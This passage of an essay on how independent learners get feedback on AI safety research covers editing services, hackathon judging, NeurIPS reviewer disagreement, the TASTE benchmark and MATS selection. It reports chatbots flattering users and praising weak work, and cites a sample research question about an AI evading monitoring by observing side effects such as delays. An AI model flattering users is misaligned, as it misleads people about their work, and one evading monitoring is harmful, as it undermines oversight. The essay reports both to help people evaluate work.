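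The hosts found the first event encouraging and stimulating, and one participant, who had little contact with people in AI safety, was eager for more discussion. Another didn't have time to attend regularly. This was a serious problem for the plan, because the familiarity Lorenz wanted depends on regular attendance. She mainly wanted people with concrete knowledge of the field, and acknowledged that they would be hard to convince that the events were worth their time. Ten such people spending 90 minutes on one project use 15 hours of expert time, enough for five careful readings of the engineer's write-up.

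There seems to be no public record of how many events followed or why they stopped. The first participant's enthusiasm suggests that isolated people would have kept coming, but the organisers were relying on busier people.

LessWrong paid an editor, Justis, to review users' drafts. In *PSA* (2025), he wrote that users with at least 100 karma could click a button under a draft to start a chat with him. He checked anything from typos to whether the argument made sense, left comments in the text, and aimed to reply within about a day. The service was free, and in four years the site had asked only one person to slow down. LessWrong's earlier announcement, *You can get feedback on ideas and external drafts too*, also invited people to send ideas without a draft or documents written elsewhere.

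Users liked it. One said Justis had pointed out several recurring faults, which improved everything the user wrote afterwards. Another got exactly the feedback he wanted, realised how much he needed to change, and still hadn't published the post. Justis said he was numerate enough to follow most technical submissions. He could probably tell the engineer that her data didn't fully support her conclusion, but she would still need a specialist to tell her whether anyone had already tried her control.

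The karma requirement excludes most newcomers. The engineer has no karma when she writes her first post, which is when she most needs an editor. Justis offered the same service on the EA Forum, where the threshold was 200 karma.

Both services depended on very few people. In a 2022 comment on *It could be useful if someone ran a copyediting service*, Justis said he handled nearly all of LessWrong's requests himself, including 32 posts that month. At that pace, he could have read about 6% of the posts the site published in February 2026. The EA Forum's earlier service relied on one employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, Aaron, who offered to read anyone's draft as part of his job. According to his post, *Feedback available for EA Forum drafts (suspended)*, the service was in wide demand. When he stopped, he invited readers to take over.

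### Paying for experts' time

Free feedback attracts many beginners, but each of them needs time from someone more experienced, and there are far fewer of those people. Apart Research's *About* page now gives a total of more than 1,700 submitted projects, up from the 485 reports Apart cited in November 2025. Even if part of the increase reflects a change in counting, Apart needs many more judges than it used to. In *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues (2026) expected over 100 teams at a biosecurity hackathon in April 2026.

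Organisers have published some of their costs:

| Scheme | Cost | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Apart hackathon | About $12,500 for 300 or more participants, or roughly $40 each | Donors and sponsors |
| ODYSSEY proceedings | About $850 per paper in promised reviewer payments | The conference's organisers |
| Alignment Journal | About $3,000 per paper in planned reviewer payments | Charitable funds |
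| LessWrong's draft service | Apparently unpublished | LessWrong |

Apart's cost per person is low partly because judges read quickly. Spending 25 minutes reading each of September's 234 entries once would take about 98 hours. At the journal's suggested rate, a standard review of an eight-page report would cost $260, so reviewing every entry this way would cost about $61,000, nearly five times the cost of a typical hackathon.

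Donors to Apart Research also pay mainly for it to find promising researchers. Scores are enough for that, and the comments that help everyone else improve are the easiest part to drop when a judge is late or the number of entries doubles. LessWrong paid its editor to make posts clearer rather than to select people, which may be why his service could give every eligible user detailed comments. Both programs depend on funding that can run out, and Apart warned in 2025 that its work would stop that June without new money.

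A learner with a salary could pay for a review herself. A review of the engineer's eight pages would cost $260, less than half the cost of each useful meeting on her hypothetical trip to San Francisco. Nobody seems to advertise this service for alignment research, but she could offer a doctoral student who works on probes a fixed fee to spend two hours on her text and code. She should first ask whether the student can accept the money, because the journal's founders found that some foreign students' visas forbid such payments, as do the rules for many government researchers. She should also tell him before he starts that she will pay the fee regardless of what he concludes.

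## How far expert reviewers agree, and how AI reviewers compare

If the engineer pays one doctoral student to read her write-up, a second student might disagree with the first. The best evidence on how often reviewers disagree comes from NeurIPS, which has twice run an experiment in which two separate sets of reviewers judged the same papers.

### Two committees for the same papers

In 2014, the conference's chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, picked about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random and had two committees judge them independently. They reanalysed the experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger repeat that their successors ran in 2021. Each copy of a paper had its own area chair, who recommended a decision, and nearly always at least three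 reviewers. Nobody told the 2021 committees that a second copy existed.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee refused | About 50% | 50.6% |
| Refused papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

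The overall disagreement looks modest mainly because both committees refused most papers. Among the papers that one committee accepted, the other refused about half.

The 2021 area chairs marked decisions that could have gone either way, and counting those as agreement lowers the disagreement rate to 16%. But in 24 cases, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous. Four other papers were accepted by one committee before the conference rejected them for a fatal flaw.

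Other conferences probably have a similar amount of noise. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the noise at ICLR without an experiment, by using the conference's reviews to simulate two committees. With three reviewers per paper, the simulated disagreement for 2021 closely matches what NeurIPS measured.

Reviewers seem better at spotting weak work than at picking the best. If NeurIPS had accepted only the roughly 3% of papers that one committee chose for talks and special mention, the other committee would have left out 89% of them. Cortes and Lawrence also compared the 2014 scores with later citations. They found no correlation among accepted papers but did find one among the 680 rejected papers they could trace to a later publication. The lack of correlation among accepted papers is weaker evidence against the reviewers than it appears, because those papers all had fairly high scores,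 which makes any link with citations harder to detect.

### What one review is worth

In 2021, a paper had about a 23% chance of being accepted by each of the two committees. If the first committee rejected it, its chance with the second was still 15%, and if the first accepted it, that chance rose to 49%. An author whose paper was rejected therefore learned fairly little about what other reviewers would think.

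The engineer would have one reader instead of a committee. Cortes and Lawrence modelled each reviewer's score as the sum of three parts:

score = quality that all reviewers see + this reviewer's general harshness or leniency + this reviewer's own opinion of the paper

The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Even after correcting for harshness, about half of the variation in a typical score came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share. So if scores follow a bell curve, two reviewers who each compared the same two papers would agree on which was better about two thirds of the time.

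The average score of several reviewers is more reliable than one reviewer's score. On these figures, shared judgment accounts for about 46% of the variation in one reviewer's raw score and 72% of the variation in the average of three. The true gain may be smaller, because a simulation based on the same model predicted that a second committee would accept about 63% of the papers the first had accepted, and the real one accepted only half.

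This doesn't mean the engineer should trust her own opinion over a reviewer's. In a survey of authors at the 2021 conference, the median author gave a paper a 70% chance of acceptance, but about 26% were accepted. About a third of the time, authors with one accepted and one rejected paper thought the rejected one was better. Co-authors disagreed about as often over which of their joint papers was better.

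She can test some criticisms herself. If the student writes that her false statements contain more negations than her true ones, she can count them, and it doesn't matter how many other reviewers would have noticed. She can't test his view that probes on small models aren't very interesting, so she needs two or three more opinions on that, preferably from people who don't work together.

### How ten researchers judged safety proposals

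NeurIPS reviewers judge finished papers, but a learner often wants to know which project to start. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested how well people and AI models choose between proposals for AI safety research. It was published as part of a fellowship run by Anthropic.

The questions came from 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to Anthropic's fellows. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals, then wrote new proposals to answer them. Filtering left 45 questions with three proposals each. A typical question was whether an AI system gets better at evading monitoring software if it can observe the software's side effects, such as delays.

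Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety then scored the proposals from 1 to 5. A 1 meant typical chatbot output, a 3 meant something a MATS fellow might pitch over lunch, and a 5 meant work worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. Four of them scored each proposal independently and reported their confidence, then split into pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. They had about ten minutes per proposal in total.

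Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of a researcher from the other pair 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, the figure was 49%. Agreement was clearly better, at 68%, only for preferences that people still held with strong confidence after a discussion. The proposals had already survived several rounds of selection, so they may have been harder to tell apart than a random batch. Still, a learner who asks an expert to choose between two plans has reason to ask how sure the expert is.

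Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used a language model to sort the causes of disagreement:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
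| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreadings and confusing text together caused nearly a quarter of the disagreements, and a writer can reduce both. If a reviewer's objection makes no sense to the engineer, she should first ask what the reviewer thinks she did. The two largest causes are harder to remove, because reasonable people can differ about whether a method will work on larger models and how much it matters if it does.

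### The 92 pairs and the 77%

To build a test for AI models, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and had strong confidence about after discussion. They used each proposal in at most ten pairs. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. For each pair, they treated the researcher's preference as the correct answer.

The human score of 77% is an estimate of how often other researchers would prefer the same proposal as one researcher did. In most pairs, the two proposals answered different questions, and often no one outside the first researcher's discussion pair had scored both. Baig and colleagues therefore took a score for each proposal from a researcher who hadn't discussed it with the first researcher, to see which came out ahead. They dropped ties, which left 85 pairs. Agreement was 83% when they used only pairs in which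 one other researcher had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 of these.

The estimate is fairly rough. It ranged from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs the ten-appearance limit removed, and one researcher supplied about 40% of the correct answers. It also applies only to pairs with a clear favourite, and human agreement would be much lower for two proposals of similar quality.

### How the models did

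Of the 19 models tested, Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, matching the researchers' choices 60% of the time. The others, including models released after Fable 5 such as Kimi K3 and Opus 5, were all close enough to 50% that they could have been guessing. The lowest scored about 41%.

Fable 5's lead could also be luck. With 92 pairs, a guesser would typically score within about five points of 50%, so the best of 19 independent guessers would be expected to score nearly 60%. However, Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, and by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time, and there is no particular reason to expect that from guessing.

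Baig and colleagues found that the models scored low partly because they favored proposals that closely answered the question, even though all reviewers had been told to judge quality instead. In the discussion of *TASTE* on LessWrong, they report that Fable 5 got 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. That would leave it right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Hiding the question raised the models' scores on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

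The engineer would face this problem if she asked a chatbot whether to balance her negations or try four more model sizes, since both plans address the same question about her probe. She could describe the two plans without mentioning that question, then ask again with the order reversed. Reversing the order moved the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. If it also changes which plan the chatbot prefers, she should ignore the chatbot's preference.

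### What choosing between proposals measures

Nobody carried out the 50 proposals, so TASTE can't show who would have picked the more successful project. It measures agreement with a small group of researchers from two organisations. If these researchers share a blind spot, a model with better judgment would lose points for disagreeing with them. Agreement is still useful to a learner who wants to know how such people would react to her plan, since many people who read fellowship applications have similar backgrounds.

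The comparison also favours the humans in one respect because, as a commenter on LessWrong pointed out, the researchers had discussed their answers, unlike the models. One of the benchmark's creators agreed that it would be fairer to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. He thought a good reasoning model should be able to gain more from extra thinking time than from a staged debate, but the commenter wanted to see the debate tried. Another commenter thought that ten minutes per proposal was too little for people, and that Fable 5 had also written very little reasoning and couldn't search the web.

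Models do much better when someone else has chosen the problem. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research tasks, each with a measurable score. Each model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent did the programming so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing to reach the score of the best expert on each task (a 2.3-fold advantage, 95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost.

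In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar split in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals, which six models wrote from the research literature available in 2025, with what researchers in the same four areas published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far short on the concrete approaches. However, this comparison measures how well a model predicts what researchers will do. A model could score lower for proposing an approach better than anything researchers tried, and it could match a popular direction without being able to assess whether that direction was worth pursuing.

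This suggests that the engineer could ask an AI which experiment would best separate the effect of truth from that of sentence length, and ask people whether truth probes are worth another sixty hours.

### Errors, earlier work and clearer reviews

A chatbot can be a useful reviewer even without good taste, because a learner can check many of its criticisms. For example, she can test the criticism that her test set shares sentences with her training set by searching for duplicates.

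A learner can also check for earlier work fairly easily if she asks a model in the right way. A commenter on a LessWrong guide to AI-assisted research advised against asking whether an idea is novel, since models are too willing to answer yes. It is better to ask the model for a long search for earlier work on the idea. If the search finds nothing, that is a stronger sign of novelty than a yes, and if it finds papers, she can read them to see whether they cover her experiment. Another commenter called related work one of the most productive things to ask a model about, partly because the search also turns up people to contact.

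AI can also help human reviewers. *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?* (Thakkar et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial at ICLR 2025. An assistant built from several language models read more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews and sent the reviewers optional suggestions where a comment was vague, seemed to misunderstand the paper or was unprofessional. About 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews, and evaluators who didn't know which version was which found the revised ones more informative.

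The assistant commented only on the reviews, and people judged the papers, so the trial isn't evidence that AI can decide which papers are good. But a learner can similarly use a chatbot to examine the reviews she receives. If a hackathon judge writes "the evaluation could be stronger", she can ask the chatbot what the judge might have meant, check each possibility against her report, and fix any problems she finds. If she can reach the judge, she can ask about the most serious possibility.

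### When a chatbot is the only reader

Someone with no human readers can easily spend months discussing a project with one chatbot, which tends to agree with her. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chatbot praises 95% of good write-ups and 90% of weak ones. Its praise would raise the engineer's estimate that her replication is good from 25% to only 26%, even if it was long, detailed and full of correct terminology.

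The LessWrong user eggsyntax wrote *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025) for people who believe such praise. Its warning signs include a long conversation or a chatbot with its memory turned on, no peer-reviewed publications in the area, and new terminology built around words like "recursive" or "emergent". Another is a chatbot telling the user that their doubts show the idea is valid. The engineer isn't claiming a breakthrough, but she has no publications, and her sixty hours of work with the chatbot have given it evidence of how much she wants the probe to work.

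The guide sets out three steps:

1. **Ask a model that hasn't seen the project.** Use a new account if possible, and otherwise turn off memory and personalisation. Decide how much weight to give the answer before reading it. Attach a document with the evidence, and ask for a critical analysis of whether the project is valid and novel, whether the maths is right, and whether this is real research or a case of someone being fooled. The suggested prompt also asks for probabilities on several competing explanations. It never mentions that the project belongs to the user, because models tend to reassure people about their own work.
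2. **Test a prediction.** State a specific hypothesis in a sentence or two, and design an experiment that would show if it is false. Register the prediction and the planned analysis publicly before collecting data, then run the experiment.
3. **Ask people.** Write the shortest and clearest version possible, with links to the model's evaluation, the registered prediction, the data and the analysis. Give one sentence on why the result matters, and ask politely for feedback.

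eggsyntax warns against the temptation to show the new model's criticism to the old one, because a chatbot that has already fooled someone can probably argue the criticism away. The user can ask the new model how to fix the problems, but it may also start to flatter her if the conversation gets long.

For the second step, the engineer could register the same prediction as in her reading group, that her probe will stay above 65% accuracy, and write down beforehand which statements she will remove to balance the negations. She can do this in an evening, and a chatbot's praise or criticism can't change the result.

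### Objections to the tests

Readers tried the first step and got mixed results. One submitted a deliberately crank-like essay claiming that ageing extends lifespan. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used from a new account, praised it lavishly, GPT-5 was more critical, and Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the reader's own view. eggsyntax had also found Gemini too flattering and planned to stop recommending it. Another reader asked GPT-5 Pro to compare a huge AI-generated text with several well-known essays, and it ranked the generated text first. These are single trials of since-replaced models, but they are a good reason to test a new model on known nonsense before trusting its praise.

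Several readers found that models criticise work more freely when it doesn't appear to be the user's own. One told the model he was involved in a grant process, without mentioning that he was the applicant.

Charlie Steiner objected that the second step defines science too narrowly. Researchers also build instruments, look for patterns in data and find simpler explanations for known results, often without a hypothesis to register. He would instead ask whether the person knows the state of the art and has done the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists. eggsyntax agreed with most of this but worried that people who had been fooled would seize on any exception. The engineer can satisfy both because she has an obvious prediction to test and a published experiment to compare it with.

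Another reader thought the guide should have covered importance, and expected people to often find something correct and new that interests nobody. He suggested asking the model in which field people want the problem solved, who the experts are, and what each would say about the project. Someone who reviewed conference papers agreed that many submissions were correct but uninteresting. eggsyntax left importance out because it is harder to judge objectively than validity or novelty. Given how models scored on TASTE, leaving it out was probably wise. The engineer may get an obvious objection from a simulated expert and deal with it before she emails the real one, but the simulation is much less useful for judging whether her topic matters.

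The same reader disliked deciding in advance how much weight to give an answer, and preferred to engage with each criticism. eggsyntax replied that people who have been fooled have usually had plenty of feedback on details and need a judgment on the whole, and that such a judgment is easy to dismiss once they have it. The reader's approach seems better for an ordinary project like the engineer's, because the engineer mostly needs to find out what is wrong with the experiment.

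One commenter once believed he had solved P versus NP, the famous problem of whether every puzzle with an easily checked answer is also easy to solve. He had found a way to turn hard puzzles into easy ones, and only later realised the easy puzzles weren't equivalent to the originals. He recommends trying several hard problems and clearly failing at them, so that the next time an idea feels certain to work, you still expect it to fail.

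## What a fellowship application tests and what the applicant hears back

Fellowships may now use AI as well as people to review applications. MATS used language models to grade applications to its summer 2026 round, and mentors then chose from the applicants who passed. An applicant like the engineer will almost certainly get a decision, but she is much less likely to get a critique. Applying can take her from an evening to most of a working week.

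### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

The fullest account of the round is an unsigned analysis dated 10 May 2026. It is apparently by MATS (2026), since it draws on individual application records. Its technical notes suggest that an AI coding agent did much of the work, and some of the commentary is wrong. For example, MATS's *D4 — Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* states that successful applicants scored visibly higher on a policy writing test, but the table beside that claim shows the same average and median for both groups. The raw counts are probably more trustworthy than the commentary.

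Applicants started with a general form, which MATS expected to take most people one to two hours. They described their background and motivation and picked one or more tracks, broad areas such as empirical research, theory or policy. They also ranked AI risks, and MATS scored how closely each ranking matched a reference list, according to MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*. A language model then removed about one in ten applicants, those who clearly fell below a minimum standard.

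In the second stage, language models graded everyone else against written rubrics. For the empirical track, which most people chose, MATS combined the grades like this:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × maths

Total scores ran from 0 to 4. Before calculating the total, MATS multiplied the research grade by 1 if the applicant's experience directly matched the projects she wanted, by 0.85 if it came from a neighbouring area, and by 0.60 if it was distant. According to MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?*, people chose the weights by judgment rather than fitting them to data.

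Suppose the engineer gets 2.5 for research, 2 for machine-learning engineering, 4 for software engineering, 2 for maths and 3 for soft skills. If she applies to work on probes, her score is 2.61, a little above the average of 2.46 among empirical applicants who reached the mentors. If the graders consider her replication distant from the projects she picks, her score falls to 2.11. Her day job may help less than she expects, because an extra point for software engineering adds only about 0.1 to the total, compared with 0.5 for an extra point for directly relevant research.

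In the third stage, applicants chose streams. A stream is one mentor's or team's group within the fellowship, and MATS's *Summer 2026* set no limit on how many a person could try. Each stream read its own applications, invited some people to interviews or work tests, and sent MATS a ranked list. MATS made offers to the people near the top and put the others on a waiting list. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these totals:

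| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the AI screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the streams | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a work test, an interview or other interest from a stream | 519 | 23.6% |
| Appeared on at least one stream's ranking | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Nearly two thirds of the applicants therefore never reached the mentors, who could have judged their research best.

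MATS's public pages support the figures at both ends of this funnel. The programme planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and MATS tells prospective applicants that it selects about 4–7% of them. MATS doesn't seem to have publicly confirmed the figures for the middle, where the analysis is inconsistent. The overview puts about 600 people in the third stage, probably counting only the empirical track. MATS's *B9 — Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* counts 1,059, apparently because it includes everyone with a list of chosen streams, whatever stage their record shows. The share who reached the streams could therefore be from 36% to 48%, depending on the definition.

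### What mentors wanted

The rubric score predicted the mentors' choices moderately well. MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* looks at empirical applicants in the third stage. When one applicant ranked by a stream is paired at random with one whom no stream ranked, the ranked applicant has the higher score 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure for the whole empirical pool is 82%, but that is partly circular because MATS used the score to decide who reached the streams.

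Mentors also differed in what they looked for. According to MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, mentors in interpretability streams gave a lot of weight to maths and research skills. Mentors in AI control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm, cared more about software engineering and soft skills. The engineer might do better with a control stream than with the interpretability streams she would naturally pick, though she would lose points in the second stage if the stream didn't match her research experience.

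A few people reached the streams by other routes. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes 14 applicants who advanced because of excellent coding-test results, 5 of whom ended up on a ranking. Neel Nanda runs his own selection process, which has relied heavily on a work task. Twenty-three of his trainees also went through the general process. Of these, 14 failed the rubric stage, but 8 of those 14 still ended up on a ranking, mostly through his process. Someone who wants to work with Nanda should read his instructions separately.

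References are harder for unaffiliated learners. MATS asks for two referees and contacts them only if the application progresses. References from people at AI safety organisations were a stronger sign than any other type of reference that a stream would rank an applicant. The engineer's manager can vouch for her code but has never seen her research. The mentor of a BlueDot project sprint, or an EleutherAI maintainer who has reviewed her contributions, could say much more about her research.

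### Work tests and AI-written answers

A work test is a timed task that imitates the research or engineering of the programme. In MATS's test of research taste, applicants evaluated a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers 393 people who took it:

| Grade | Applicants | Share ranked by a stream |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 47% |
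| Meets expectations | 173 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 12% |
| Flagged for misusing AI | 24 | 12% |

The 24 people in the last row averaged about 64 points, the same as the top group, so their scores would have looked excellent without the flag.

Other tests took much longer. The "Megastream", a group of mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI and other organisations who share one application, set a five-hour research-engineering task. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports that 87 people finished it and the Megastream rejected 80 of them. Those 80 spent about 400 hours on the task in total, although 29% of them made it onto some stream's ranking. Rubric scores were almost unrelated to results on the task, partly because everyone who took it had already scored well on the rubric, which makes any relationship hard to see.

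MATS has since moved more of its testing to earlier in the application. For the winter 2027 round, the general form included a 20-minute reasoning test and two long answers of about 200 to 600 words. Empirical applicants who passed could have to take one or two standard assessments, including a coding test of three to five hours, before choosing any streams. Applications closed on 6 September, with offers due in early to mid-November. An applicant can now spend a full day applying before learning whether any mentor is interested.

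MATS graded applications with AI but forbids applicants to use AI to write any part of them, unless a particular test allows it. Many seem to have used it anyway. MATS's *B7 — Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that Pangram, a detector the EA Forum also uses, flagged at least one answer from 37% of the applicants it checked. Streams later ranked 5.1% of applicants whose answer about the most important AI risks was flagged, compared with 9.7% of those whose answer to that question looked human. Weaker applicants may be more likely to use a chatbot, so the flag didn't necessarily cause the gap. But MATS may disqualify applicants for using AI, which is reason enough for the engineer to write her own answers.

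### How hard other programmes are to get into

MATS used to be much easier to enter. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. Published rates for other programmes are patchy, and two of the figures below come from successful applicants, who may have misremembered or been told wrong:

| Programme | Share who get in | Steps after the form |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 5.7% | AI grading, then work tests and interviews that vary by stream |
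| SPAR, autumn 2025 | About 18%, by a participant's account | An interview with the mentor, if the mentor is interested |
| Pivotal | Typically about 3% | Short video interview, work task, personal interview |
| ERA | About 1%, by a successful applicant's account | A recorded answer to a prompt, then an hour's interview |

Pivotal, which runs nine-week fellowships in London, says similar programmes accept 1–5% of applicants. Anthropic and LASR Labs don't seem to publish their acceptance rates. Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, takes applications all year, and doesn't require a PhD or published papers. LASR Labs, where teams of three or four write a paper in 13 weeks, gives applicants a skills assessment and an interview.

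A programme's average acceptance rate can hide large differences between its projects. At SPAR, mentors choose which applicants to take. SPAR's *Advice for applying* reports that in autumn 2025 the most popular project received 249 applications and the least popular five. If each had taken two people, the acceptance rates would have been 0.8% and 40%. SPAR marks projects with few applications on its website, and people who apply to more projects get in more often. The engineer could reasonably apply to one well-known mentor and four lesser-known ones whose projects need a good programmer.

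### What an application costs

One applicant to MATS's summer 2024 round timed the whole process at 31 hours. The attempt was unusually successful. Twelve mentors invited the applicant to interview, and five accepted them. The applicant had nine interviews in a single week. They answered written questions from 13 mentors, but only three of them offered an interview. One acceptance came from a mentor whose questions the applicant had not had time to answer.

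Another applicant, in a later round, spent 22 hours and got no offer:

- 4 hours on the general form
- 13 hours on applications to particular streams
- 2 hours on a coding test
- 3 hours on a work test, for a mentor the applicant hadn't even applied to.

The same person applied to six other programmes in the same period. The seven applications took 61 hours in total, counting a shared coding test once, about as long as the engineer spent on her replication. The later applications took less time because the applicant could adapt the answers written for MATS, and the Astra fellowship accepted the same references and coding score.

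Some of the difficulties of applying are hard to foresee. In *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* (2026), a MATS fellow who had applied to seven programmes points out that spending 20 minutes reading about each of ten mentors takes more than three hours, before the applicant answers any questions. Programmes often don't tell applicants how many rounds to expect, and several set their deadlines on the same weekend. Both problems favour students over people with full-time jobs. During one timed test, the monitoring software cancelled the fellow's session without explanation, and the application stayed in consideration only because the fellow had also recorded the screen.

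To help people decide whether to apply, Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* offers a calculator. It amounts to this formula:

expected value = P(acceptance) × (stipend and benefits + intangible value − value of the alternative) + value of information − cost of applying

One of Pivotal's examples is an undergraduate with a 2% chance of getting in. The fellowship is worth £7,500 in money and £8,000 in other ways, which is £12,500 more than the £3,000 the student would otherwise earn from part-time work. A 2% chance of that gain is worth £250. Adding £10 for information and subtracting £80 for the four hours spent applying, at £20 an hour, leaves £180, so the student should apply.

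Pivotal allows £10 for everything an applicant learns from the process and its result, though it accepts that some people will learn more. If the engineer applied only for feedback, and valued three evening hours at £20 each, she would be spending £60 worth of time on £10 worth of information. The reason to apply is the chance of getting in. A discouraged applicant argued in the comments that how much people learn also depends on that chance, because most applications get no feedback and interviews teach more than forms do. Pivotal thought the amounts were too small to change whether applying was worthwhile. However, Pivotal also wants more applicants, and if the student's chance were really 0.2% instead of 2%, the £180 gain would become a £45 loss.

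### What comes back

The most useful feedback in a fellowship application may come from the interviews, before any decision. The 2024 applicant's interviews mostly lasted 15 to 30 minutes, and some mentors used them to brainstorm research ideas or just answer questions. The engineer would struggle to arrange twelve such conversations with specialists any other way. But mentors offer interviews to applicants they already like, much as Apart gives its longest feedback to the best hackathon teams.

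Rejected applicants get a letter. For *How to Properly Reject AI Safety Fellowship Applicants*, CalEA (2026) collected rejection letters from more than 20 organisations and used Claude to look for common features. The letters came from CalEA, colleagues and some of the organisations, so they aren't a random sample, and CalEA doesn't reproduce them. Nearly all the letters advise people to reapply. Almost half mention BlueDot by name, and many mention 80,000 Hours. They also often suggest publishing work where others can see it. A few organisations send only a few generic sentences.

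The engineer can't learn from any of this what was wrong with her application. People who narrowly missed a place and people who applied to the wrong kind of programme get the same advice to reapply. A referral to BlueDot could help someone who has never heard of it, but anyone who has already taken its courses may feel stuck at the start, as CalEA notes. The advice to publish is better because a public write-up gives the next reviewer something to judge.

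Some organisations do more:

- MATS sends different letters at different stages. One of CalEA's colleagues who reached the third stage got long, personalised comments on a work test, with resources for that particular project. A language model had generated much of this feedback.
- ML4Good, which runs training camps, has seven versions of its letter. It invites overqualified people to apply as teachers, puts those who narrowly missed a place on a waiting list, and points people who chose the wrong stream to a better one.
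- Constellation, which runs Astra, describes what it looks for and what past applicants did to stand out.
- MARS, a part-time research programme, writes again about a month later with more information and encouragement.
- Horizon, which places people in American policy jobs, invites its best rejected applicants to a workshop in Washington at its own expense and offers them $400 towards having future applications reviewed.

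Of these, only the MATS letter clearly contains a critique of the applicant's work. Its AI-generated comments could still be useful, because the applicant can check them against the task. If one reads "you didn't consider whether the effect would survive a different dataset", she can reread her answer to see whether that's true. She has less reason to trust a general criticism of her research taste, because models matched researchers poorly on that kind of judgment.

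Letters can also be wrong. The participant who reported SPAR's 18% acceptance rate had first received an email rejecting them from every project. Two mentors who had interviewed the applicant were surprised by the rejection and got in touch, and Kairos cleared up the misunderstanding. A learner who gets an unexplained rejection after a good interview loses nothing by sending the mentor a polite note.

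### Why programmes rarely give reasons

Workload is the most obvious reason for organisers not to write personal notes to applicants who don't get an offer. If a note takes ten minutes, MATS would have needed about 346 hours, or nearly nine working weeks, to write to all 2,077 such applicants in summer 2026. That seems too much to ask on behalf of people who spent an hour or two on a form. Writing only to the 393 who interested a stream but got no offer would have taken about 66 hours, and writing only to the 63 on the waiting list would have taken 10 or 11. These applicants also put the most time into applying.

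Legal risk is another reason to withhold feedback. Someone with experience of high-volume recruitment, replying to CalEA, warned that in some countries giving a reason for a rejection could suggest unlawful discrimination. The same person favoured general comments for people who fail the first screen and individual comments for finalists.

Organisers may also not know why an applicant was rejected, at least when mentors choose. A mentor who picks two people out of 80 probably hasn't written down what was wrong with the other 78 applications, and many may have had nothing wrong with them. SPAR says its mentors often have more strong applicants than places and that some look for very specific skills. "You were good, but someone else knew more about economics" would be an honest explanation, and the engineer would learn something about choosing projects but little about her research.

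Organisers can avoid most of these difficulties by describing the applicants as a group. Jacob did this in *Lateral Workshop Applications*, after a three-day workshop for experienced professionals received more than 700 applications. He found that most of the people who fell short hadn't absorbed what the AI safety field considers important, and the organisers interviewed nearly everyone who could explain those priorities clearly. Many applicants repeated their CV when asked about their strengths. The workshop discouraged but didn't ban applications written by language models, and these did consistently worse. He thought they sounded alike in both reasoning and tone, which hid the good ideas of stronger applicants.

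Jacob also admitted that the reviewers had surely misread a handful of people. Rejected applicants can't tell from his post whether they were misread or which of his points apply to them. But the post took one person perhaps a few hours, carries little legal risk, and helps people who haven't applied yet. It is hard to see why any programme wouldn't publish one.

### Proposals for better letters

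CalEA proposes several ways to do better, and has doubts about each:

| Proposal | CalEA's doubts |
|---|---|
| A standard letter with resources, which any programme could copy | Programmes may not think it fits them |
| Passing promising applicants directly to another programme | Programmes may not trust each other's judgment or have the time, and people tailor applications to each programme |
| A shared database of rejected applicants, which is already in development | It may conflict with data-protection law |
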